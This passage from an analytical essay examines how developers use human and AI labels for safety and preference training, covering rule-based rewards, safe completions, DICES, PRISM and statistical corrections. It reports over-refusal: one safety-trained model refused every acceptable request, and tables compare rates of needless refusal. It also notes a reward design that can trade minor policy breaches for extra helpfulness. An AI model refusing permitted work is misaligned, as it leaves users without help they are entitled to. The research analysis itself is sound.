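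Taste also changes, which makes correct labels go out of date. The caption contest could show how quickly this happens, since its rankings cover about eight years. But Zhou and colleagues divided their contests at random, so the training and test sets both contain old and new cartoons. Their 82.4% shows that a model can learn readers' taste over the whole period, but not that a model trained on the past can predict what readers will like next year.

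A better test would be to train on the oldest 279 contests and test on the newest 100. If accuracy stayed near 82%, a developer could rely on old labels for years. If it fell towards the 67% that GPT-4o scored without training, the developer would need fresh votes regularly. The magazine collects votes every week, but a developer who wants to please a different audience has to get them elsewhere.

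A popular model can also make its own preference labels obsolete. If millions of people ask it for a line for a leaving party and many of them get the same joke, the joke will stop being funny. The raters who preferred it reported their own reaction correctly, but an AI judge trained on their labels would not detect the change.

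## Safety judgements

Unlike a joke, which its audience is right to judge, an unsafe answer can hurt people who never see it. A rater may find nothing wrong with such an answer because they don't know what someone could do with it. Asking raters "Is this answer safe?" also combines three judgements in one label: how likely and how severe the harm is, which is a matter of fact; whether a written rule forbids the answer; and where the line between acceptable and unacceptable should lie, which is a matter of values.

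### One request, three judgements

A user who asks a chatbot which methods car thieves use most could be a worried owner, a novelist or a thief. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses this kind of question to illustrate a borderline case. OpenAI's policy allows its models to answer with only a broad overview of commonly known methods.

To estimate the harm, someone needs to know how many of the people asking are thieves, whether those thieves would learn anything new from the answer, and how much a victim loses in a theft. Police, insurers and vehicle-security engineers have evidence about these things. A hundred raters without that knowledge could all approve a sentence that reveals a serious weakness in a popular lock.

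Applying the rule is a separate job from deciding what it should be, since a person who thinks a policy too strict or too lax can still apply it correctly. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing forbids "meaningful facilitation", which covers answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. It would allow an answer saying that thieves look for unlocked cars, but not a procedure for disabling the immobiliser on a particular model of car. The two jobs overlap here, because judging whether an answer lowers the barrier requires some knowledge of what makes the act difficult.

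Even perfect answers to both would not show where the line should be. Let p be the share of askers who would use the answer to commit a theft they could not otherwise have committed. Let b be the benefit to each of the others and h the harm of one theft. If one simply adds up benefits and harms, answering is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If a theft counts as 999 times the benefit to an honest asker, the chatbot should answer only if no more than one asker in 1,000 is a thief. If it counts as 9,999 times, the limit is one in 10,000. Suppose experts agree that one asker in 5,000 is a thief. The chatbot should then answer under the first weighting and refuse under the second, and nobody can determine from crime statistics which weighting is right. Some people would also reject weighing total benefits against total harms, because they think small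 benefits to many people can't justify a serious loss to one.

### Turning a policy into a reward

Applying a written rule is the easiest of the three judgements to automate. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method from OpenAI, whose policy sorted requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those it should refuse more gently. For example, a user asking about methods of self-harm should get a reply that acknowledges their distress but withholds the methods.

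The researchers then broke good and bad behaviour into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as the grader gave the probability that each statement was true. The total reward for an answer was

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where φ_i is usually the grader's probability for statement i and w_i is its weight. This resembles a rubric, but a program fitted the weights instead of a person choosing them. For each request, the researchers generated four answers whose order followed from the policy. For a request the model should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer containing the forbidden material. The program adjusted the weights until, as far as possible, each better answer scored at least one point more than each worse one.

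People still contributed in two ways. R_helpful came from an ordinary reward model trained on human preference labels for helpfulness. The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts, but these labels recorded whether each statement was true rather than which answer people preferred. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

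For comparison, OpenAI trained another model on safety labels from annotators who knew the policy and had worked on similar data for months. Researchers then judged answers from each model without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training data | Answers free of forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
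| Helpfulness labels and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, and rule-based rewards score highest on it. But using F1 involves a judgement about how to weigh safety against willingness to answer, because it treats a point of each as equal. If a point of unsafe answers counted as five times as bad as a point of needless refusals, the model trained on human safety labels would rank first. F1 also ranks the model with no safety training above the one trained on human safety labels. On a public set of unsafe requests, the model with no safety training avoided forbidden content only 69% of the time according to an automatic check, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human safety labels.

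The needless refusals do not show that the annotators were bad judges of safety. The first model trained on their labels refused every acceptable request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of examples. Only a third of the acceptable requests came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on too few examples showing that refusing could be wrong. The researchers then added refusals by hand, and the table shows the results after this fix. Some annotators did bring in their own habits, though, such as favouring replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would be no use to someone in another country.

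This is good evidence that a detailed policy is hard to convey through preference labels and easier to convey by writing it down for a grader, but not that the policy was right. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and they leave its design to others.

### Reasoning about the rules

OpenAI next used deliberative alignment to teach its o1 and o3 models to work through a policy before answering. According to Yuan and colleagues, developers add the relevant policy to a request, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model that can also see the policy discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining requests and use these examples for supervised fine-tuning, so that the trained model learns to recall the rules. Finally, they train the model further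 with reinforcement learning.

Models trained in this way still had to choose between complying and refusing, and they relied heavily on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance, which would be equally useful to an attacker however the request was worded. o3 fully answered the request that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that begins "Tell me how to light".

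Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses less on the user's intent and more on the content of the answer. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and refusing with an explanation and an alternative. If the user says they want to do harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

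During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores an answer's safety under the policy from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score indirectly, for example by suggesting a legitimate way to reach the user's underlying goal. For the question about car thieves, with invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

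| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure for stealing a particular model | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Broad overview of common methods | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The same overview with slightly too much detail | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The first four rows show why the method discourages both dangerous answers and bare refusals. The last row shows a weakness in multiplying the two scores, which is that extra help can make up for a minor breach, even though Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Whether the model learns to commit such breaches depends on how steeply the safety score falls, so the people who design that scale also decide how much extra help it takes to outweigh a minor breach.

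### How well safe completion works

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A controlled experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered something other than a flat refusal. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differ in many other ways.

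Yuan and colleagues also measured how much harm the remaining unsafe answers could do. They gave a reasoning model a scale that combined the severity of the harm with its likelihood, and did not show it the policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the reasoning model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Separating the harm estimate from the rule check is sensible, because a model can break a rule without doing harm, or cause harm by following a bad rule. But a language model made the estimate, and in biology a mistake about which details matter could be serious, so specialists would need to check its ratings before anyone relied on them.

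People did check the results for crime and other illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts, again without seeing the policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers also chose the answer that better balanced helping with avoiding harm, and they clearly favoured the newer method. These choices are preference labels, used here to check OpenAI's judgement of that balance. Yuan and colleagues say the ratings reflect general public perceptions of safety, but they recruited people with a strong record in knowledge work, who may not be typical of the public. Such reviewers are also poorly placed to judge whether an answer would actually help a criminal.

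*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method changes only what a refusal contains, not which requests the model refuses, so a developer could adopt it without reconsidering what to refuse.

### What DICES measured

Automation works best once people have agreed on a rule, and there is good evidence that they judge safety differently. To study those differences, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected unusually many ratings for each conversation. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. In the larger part of the dataset, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the smaller part, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350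 conversations. The researchers recruited raters of varied ages, genders and ethnic groups, then removed 19 whose work looked careless, such as those who gave every conversation the same label.

In DICES-350, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rating for the whole conversation "unsafe". Just over 60% of the resulting ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

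This design makes disagreement hard to interpret because the overall label combines all three kinds of judgement. Whether a claim is misinformation is a factual question, deciding whether the chatbot promoted a brand mostly requires applying a rule, and how much bias is tolerable depends on values. Two raters who both choose "unsafe" may have noticed different problems.

Trust and safety specialists at Google also labelled the conversations. They disagreed with the majority on 34% of all conversations, and on 30% of all conversations the specialist said "unsafe" while the majority said "safe". These disagreements are ambiguous in the same way, because the specialists may have recognised dangers that other raters missed, known the rules better, or applied a stricter threshold. The specialists recorded reasons for their labels, so researchers could sort the disagreements by cause. Better information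 for raters might remove those that came from facts or rules, but specialists have no special authority on how strict the threshold should be.

### How much does a rater's background matter?

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the DICES ratings by demographic group in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. A majority vote among the White raters alone would have recorded the exchange as safe.

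The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, but the pattern across the dataset is more complicated. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how strict raters were and how bad conversations were. Neither gender nor membership of any of the main ethnic groups had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" label, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were an estimated 53.5% lower than White men's. A developer who balanced a panel by gender and ethnicity separately could still miss differences like these.

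However, these estimates rest on few people. Of the 252 raters in the full analysis, only 24, men and women combined, were in the group the researchers call Asian, which excludes South Asian raters. Allowing for combinations of characteristics also raised the share of variation the model attributed to demographic factors and the phase of data collection only from 28.1% to 29.7%. Background clearly matters in some cases, but it is a poor predictor of a particular rater's judgements.

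Developers who want to respect these differences still have to choose how to combine the labels. Zhang and colleagues note that some practitioners aim for a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the model should. That protects a minority whose objection a majority vote would override, but it is very sensitive to mistakes. If each rater wrongly flags a harmless answer 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 4% of harmless answers get at least one flag with four raters, and about 65% do with 104 raters. A developer could instead have the model refuse only when a certain share of any one group objects, but would then have to decide which groups count and what share is enough. Omar and colleagues face the same decision when they test an AI judge within separate groups.

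### PRISM and the choice of a single model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied not only safety but also what people want from a model when they discuss contested subjects. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but some conversations had to be about their values and others about something controversial in their community. They usually saw answers from four models at a time and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

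In a survey beforehand, nearly everyone agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average importance ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average rating for whether a model should reflect the participant's own values was 54, and answers varied widely. So people differed in their values and in whether they wanted a model to share them.

The ranking of the models depended on whom the researchers asked and what they asked about. Mistral's 7B model rose seven places when they counted only participants in Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. Refusals lowered a model's rating. Samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so some of these movements may be due to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues later found that many PRISM participants rated the same exchange inconsistently. All the models are now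 obsolete, which makes the individual rankings less useful than the method.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 White Americans, the American sample as a whole tended to be more satisfied than when it was a representative group of 100 Americans, but non-White participants tended to be less satisfied. The most popular model had a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among four. That is well above the 25% expected if all the models were equally liked, so participants did share some preferences, but most would still have chosen a different model.

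PRISM shows that a panel's composition can change the outcome, but not that any of these preferences should decide what a model refuses. As Kirk and colleagues point out, people may want things that are bad for them or for others, and the person rating an answer about car theft is seldom the victim of a theft it enables.

### Asking the public about the rules

A developer can ask people about the policy itself instead of inferring it from thousands of ratings. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's constitution. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

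OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read.

On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. Some of the agreement may also come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the text of the Model Spec, since OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how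 the model interpreted the document.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. However, reading every response by hand would be impractical for a much larger survey.

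OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on an AI news site, the changes included new guidelines on generating political content. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change more fundamental rules.

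Some of this caution is justified. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, so someone who approved of an erotic story may not have considered how the same permission would affect children. A single political message may also look harmless to someone who isn't thinking about a campaign that sends a million of them. Still, although OpenAI consulted the participants, it chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions itself, and it did not go back to ask them whether the new rules reflected their views. It lists legitimacy among the study's limitations.

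### Consistent rules or wider participation?

Some developers would argue that safety needs clearer rules more than it needs more raters. Without precise instructions, annotators fall back on their own habits, as they did with the US hotline, and recruiting more of them would not change that. Users who make the same request should also get the same treatment, regardless of who labelled similar cases. Written rules are quicker to correct than preference labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the rules gives outsiders a reference point for criticism, which unexplained preference labels cannot provide.

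Critics reply that someone has to write the rules, and that a consistent model applies the values of whoever wrote them to everyone. A policy that treated the lynching exchange as harmless banter would be easy to automate and produce the same verdict every time. High accuracy against that policy could make the mistake harder to notice. Mu and colleagues themselves warn that moving safety feedback from people to language models reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases.

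The case for clear rules is convincing when the question is whether an answer breaks a rule. Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels can produce a more harmless model than human labels also supports it. But neither is relevant to who should choose the rules, and the critics are right about that question. Collecting more preference labels would not fully answer their objection, because the developer would still decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

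For the question about car thieves, a developer should therefore base its estimate of harm on advice from people who study theft and on records of how criminals have used such answers. Where those experts disagree, it should look for better evidence before considering a vote. An AI grader can then apply the policy to millions of answers. People who know the policy well should check a sample of the grader's decisions, concentrating on borderline cases, where even trained people often disagree with automatic labels. In Mu and colleagues' data, human annotators disagreed with about 15% of the automatic decisions that a request was acceptable. These checks need human labels, but the labels should record whether the answer broke the policy, not whether the checker liked it.

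Preference labels are useful for choosing between answers that the policy already allows. Raters can say which of two overviews is more useful to a car owner, or which refusal sounds less accusing. The labels can also show a developer that its line between acceptable and unacceptable answers is far from where most people, or most members of a particular group, would put it.

People should be able to see and challenge the process for moving the line. At a minimum, the developer would publish the current rule and the expert estimates behind it, consult the people who might be harmed as well as those who use the model, and then explain why it rejected each proposal it turned down. Where the possible harm extends well beyond a company's customers, as with biological weapons, there is a strong case for leaving the decision to a legislature or regulator.

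## How to spend a small budget of human labels

An AI judge that fails a replacement test can still reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, as long as the developer measures the judge's errors and corrects for them. Statisticians call one family of these corrections prediction-powered inference.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's condolence notes (A) to an old model's (B). An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks A 70% of the time. The developer then draws another 400 pairs at random from the same source, and both the judge and people label them. The judge again picks A 70% of the time, but people pick it only 58% of the time. The corrected estimate is the AI average plus the average human-minus-AI difference on the shared pairs:

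$$0.70 + (0.58 - 0.70) = 0.58$$

Without the correction, the 10,000 AI labels would give the developer an estimate that was 12 points too high, with a standard error of only about 0.005.

The corrected figure here is the same as the human one, but the AI labels help when the 400 pairs are not quite typical. If the judge had picked A on 73% of them, compared with 70% of the larger set, the small sample would probably have contained more good notes from the new model than usual. The corrected estimate would then be 0.70 + (0.58 − 0.73), or 55%.

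The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual pairs. At 75% agreement they differ on 100 of the 400 pairs. The judge picks A and people pick B on 74 of these, and the reverse happens on 26. The human-minus-AI difference has a variance of 0.25 − 0.12², or about 0.236, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.236}{400} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.025$$

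The 400 human labels alone also give a standard error of 0.025, so the 10,000 AI labels add no precision here. If the AI labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, the standard error would fall to about 0.018. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 730 of them.

A developer can do better by giving the AI labels less weight. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of estimates that start from the human labels and add a fraction of the gap between the judge's results on the large and small sets. A fraction of 1 gives the full correction above. In this example, the best fraction is about a half at 75% agreement and three-quarters at 86%.

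| Agreement | Standard error, full correction | Equivalent human labels | Standard error, best fraction | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.025 | 400 | 0.022 | 515 |
| 86% | 0.018 | 730 | 0.017 | 810 |

These corrections fix the average but don't change individual labels. The judge might overrate A by 24 points on notes to colleagues and not at all on notes to friends, and the developer would see only the 12-point average. The developer could correct each type separately, but would then have about 200 human labels for each.

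*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output. At 75% agreement, the judge picks A on 89% of the pairs where people pick A and on 44% of those where people pick B. If people prefer A on a share q of all pairs, then 0.89q + 0.44(1 − q) should equal 0.70, the share on which the judge picks A. Solving for q again gives 58%.

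### How much a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that AI labels can't cut the number of human-checked answers by more than half when every answer is right or wrong and the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the tested model's answers. This limit holds whichever correction the developer uses and however many AI labels they add.

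To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 80% accurate. The most useful such judge would reject the 20% of answers that are wrong and another 20% that are right. All the answers it approved would then be right, as would half of those it rejected. The variance left for human labels to resolve would fall from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so 100 human labels would be as informative as 160 without the judge. In this best case the multiplier is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches two only as that accuracy approaches 100%.

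Developers will often need to test a new model that is better than any available judge. Using a judge then saves only a limited share of the human labels, and Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than this limit allows. A judge that is clearly more accurate than the tested model can save more.

The proof does not apply directly to taste, since no independent fact settles which condolence note is better, but the savings there can be even smaller. With unlimited AI labels and the best fraction, the multiplier is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and individual human labels. On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated correlation of 0.36 gives a multiplier of about 1.15. Even a perfect judge would be limited to a correlation of about 0.53 and a multiplier of 1.39, because no judge can remove the variation in individual people's votes.

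If the aim is to measure how people would vote, AI labels save the fewest human labels on the judgements where people disagree most.

### Correcting a training run

Developers can apply the same correction during training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the labels. The method calculates the loss on all the AI-labelled pairs, then subtracts the average difference between the AI-label loss and the human-label loss on the pairs that have both kinds of label. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method gives more weight to those that the current model would be likely to write.

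To test it, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in an existing set of human preferences to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates at the less random of two settings for generating text.

| Training | Summaries | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.8% | 44.0% |
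| Mixed labels, no correction | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed labels, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| All human labels | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered nearly all the benefit of a fully human-labelled dataset. However, the comparison leaves out a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with human labels, so the AI labels may have contributed little. A developer with a small budget would most want to see that missing comparison. Training is more complicated than estimating an average, but in the condolence example, a judge that agreed with people 60% of the time would raise the standard error of the fully corrected average to 0.031, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

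Random flips are also milder than real bias, because they don't consistently favour long or formal answers. Xia and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which a small Qwen model acted as the judge and a larger one stood in for the human rater. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model supplied every label. This shows that the method can move a model towards a better judge's choices, but the test used no human labels.

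Frankel and colleagues address a weakness of methods that remove all of the judge's bias. Such methods can't reduce the noise below a floor set by the number of human labels, however many AI labels they use. ABC-Align accepts some bias in return for less noise. If B is the judge's bias and V is the variance of the best unbiased correction, the ideal share of the bias to remove is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V}$$

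The formula applies to the direction in which each training step moves the model, but the condolence example can illustrate it. At 75% agreement, V is about 0.022², or 0.00047. A 12-point bias gives a = 0.97, so the developer should remove nearly all of it. If the bias were only two points and V stayed the same, a would be 0.46. Removing about half of the bias, rather than all of it, would then cut the typical error from 2.2 points to 1.5.

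B is hard to estimate. With 400 shared pairs and 75% agreement, the estimate of the bias has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the developer could not tell a two-point bias from none. ABC-Align must estimate the balance during training from limited human data, and the formula's ideal savings assume that this estimate is correct.

The researchers trained reward models with trusted labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs. With 1% trusted labels and a simulated judge that was wrong 20% of the time, ABC-Align predicted held-out preferences with 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a rival method that removed all the bias and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. For DPO, they used trusted labels on 5%, 10% or 30% of the pairs. ABC-Align reached 72% with 5% trusted labels, while training on trusted labels alone reached 68% with 30%.

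Some of these results need explaining before anyone relies on them. In one experiment, the judge was an untrained scoring layer whose choices matched the trusted labels exactly half the time. It should have added no information about preferences, yet ABC-Align still scored 71%, against 66% for the trusted labels alone. Something other than information from the judge must have produced that gain, and it may have contributed to the other gains too. The DPO experiment took its trusted labels from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's scores, so it tested whether a few good AI labels can correct many bad ones.

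### Sending hard cases to people

The methods so far spread human labels at random. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, concentrate them on pairs that the AI judge has probably got wrong:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those choices, then measure how far it scores GPT-4o's pick above the other answer.
3. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake. The researchers reverse the labels with the most negative gaps and send the next group to people.
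4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, which they repeat to give them more influence, and on the AI labels with the largest gaps. Then they repeat the process.

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, this method raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, models trained on the resulting data also won slightly more often than models trained on all the human labels.

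Choosing hard cases was only part of the reason. Xu and colleagues' full method reached 87.7% accuracy on the conversation data. When they stopped repeating the human labels and discarding doubtful AI ones, five rounds of targeted labelling gave 75.8%, compared with 75.7% for five rounds with no human labels. A developer who buys labels for hard cases and simply adds them to the training data may therefore gain almost no accuracy.

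The accuracy on HH-RLHF in the RLTHF test is also surprisingly high, given that Lee and colleagues' reward model for helpful conversation reached only 76.0% using only human labels. The labels in the RLTHF test may have been unusually clean or easy to predict, so a similar reduction in human labelling is less likely where raters often disagree.

The method can miss a judge's most consistent errors. If GPT-4o nearly always favours formal condolence notes, the reward model will learn to favour them too. It will then score the formal notes GPT-4o picked well above the alternatives and mark those labels as safe. People will mostly see the pairs that the judge labelled inconsistently. Xu and colleagues check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data.

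Hard pairs also make a bad audit sample, because they overstate the judge's error rate. Suppose a judge is wrong on 40% of the hardest tenth of pairs and on 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, but a developer who checked only the hardest tenth would estimate 40%. To estimate the overall rate, the developer needs to check a random sample as well, or record each pair's chance of selection and adjust for it.

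Some pairs are hard to judge because people disagree about them. One rater's choice on such a pair is weak evidence of what others prefer, and repeating it in the training data gives that person's taste extra weight. Asking three or four people would use more of the budget but would show whether the judge was wrong or people had no shared preference.

A developer can also split the budget between exact scores and cheaper comparisons. In *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two AI models each estimate a quantity, such as how polite a message is, and a person either gives an exact score or says which estimate is closer. The paper shows that a developer always needs some exact scores. For example, if both models rate a cold condolence note as warm, choosing the closer rating won't reveal how wrong they both are. The paper also shows that comparisons are worth adding only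 if they provide enough information for their price. Its politeness experiment derived the comparisons from existing human scores, so it does not show how accurately people compare estimates or how much time this saves.

### Predicting individual raters

A developer might also save labels by asking each person a few questions and having a model predict the rest of their answers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained raters. In each of two tasks, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, 21 raters compared 100 pairs of answers, choosing A, B or neutral. A language model then predicted each rater's choices on 60 other pairs from up to eight of that rater's past choices, sometimes with the rater's spoken explanation of each one.

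The recommended setup gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of a rater's choices with explanations. The model correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness choices, compared with 48.2% without any information about the rater. For helpfulness, this information raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.8%. Explanations improved accuracy most, while records of the rater's clicks and time spent on each part often reduced it.

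Despite those gains, the predictions averaged over all the setups were not significantly better than guessing each rater's most frequent answer every time. The difference was −1.9 points for harmlessness and +4.2 for helpfulness. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the rater's answer 36–37% of the time. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority's answer would score zero on these cases, but choosing at random among three options would score 33%.

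The hardest raters to predict were those who often disagreed with others and, for helpfulness, those who often chose neutral. Replacing people with simulations would therefore lose information mainly about the people whose views an ordinary AI judge already misses. Raters in the study did not judge the same pairs twice, so we don't know how accurately even a perfect model could predict their choices. The study also used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

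### Choosing whom to ask

If a judge predicts some people's preferences better than others', a developer can collect more labels from the people it predicts badly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that estimates how much error each new human label would remove, then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the training data represents poorly. A developer can also prioritise a chosen group, such as students who will use a tutoring system.

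One tested setting uses an extra weight of (U + 0.5)⁻⁶, where U measures from 0 to 1 how well the data represents a person. If U is 0.7 for one person and 0.9 for another, a label for the first counts about 2.5 times as much as one that would remove the same amount of error for the second. The rule recalculates U after each choice, so the first person's advantage shrinks as the data represents their preferences better.

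With trusted labels on 20% of comparisons, this approach closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on trusted labels alone. But the training experiments used fictional profiles with synthetic preferences. Ding and colleagues also tested the rule on real people's survey answers, but only to decide which answers to collect.

The rule may miss some of the AI labels' errors when it is used with real people. A person's preferences aren't known in advance, so the rule estimates these errors from the predictions of three other language models. If all four models are wrong in the same way about what, say, elderly Malaysians want, the estimated error will be small and the rule will rarely select them for human labelling. A developer can guard against this by reserving some labels for each group regardless of the estimates.

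Splitting a small budget across many groups leaves too few labels to measure each group's preferences precisely. If 400 labels cover 13 groups equally, each group gets about 31, and a result of 58% for one group would have a standard error of nearly nine points. A sample this small may reveal a serious failure, such as a judge that usually picks the opposite of what the group prefers, but it can't support a fine adjustment for each group. The developer has to choose which groups matter most to the decision before buying the labels.

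### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, and each label matters more when there are fewer. If 20 hostile raters each contribute one of the 400 labels on condolence notes and switch it from B to A, they raise the corrected estimate by five points. If people had labelled all 10,400 pairs, the same 20 labels would have moved the result by 0.2 points. Limiting how many labels each person can supply and assigning pairs at random both make such manipulation harder.

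Careless raters cause a different error. If a fifth of the raters click at random, the measured preference for A falls from 58% to about 56%, because random votes pull the result towards an even split. Random votes also lower the raters' agreement with the judge, so the developer may blame the judge for the raters' mistakes.

Repeated pairs and a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a kind note beside an insult, can help identify careless raters. Agreement with the majority is a bad test because it also excludes careful raters with unusual tastes.

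Raters who use AI are harder to catch, since a chatbot can be consistent and choose the kind note every time. 404 Media reported on such raters in 2026. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarising task. That task involved writing, so the rate for preference labels could be quite different.

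When some of the supposedly human labels come from a chatbot, a correction based on them can look more precise while being less accurate. Suppose the judge and people agree 75% of the time, but 30% of the labels come from a chatbot that chooses exactly as the judge does. People's apparent preference for A rises from the true 58% to 61.6%. The judge's apparent agreement with people rises to 82.5%, which makes it look better than it is, and the standard error of the corrected estimate falls from 0.025 to 0.021.

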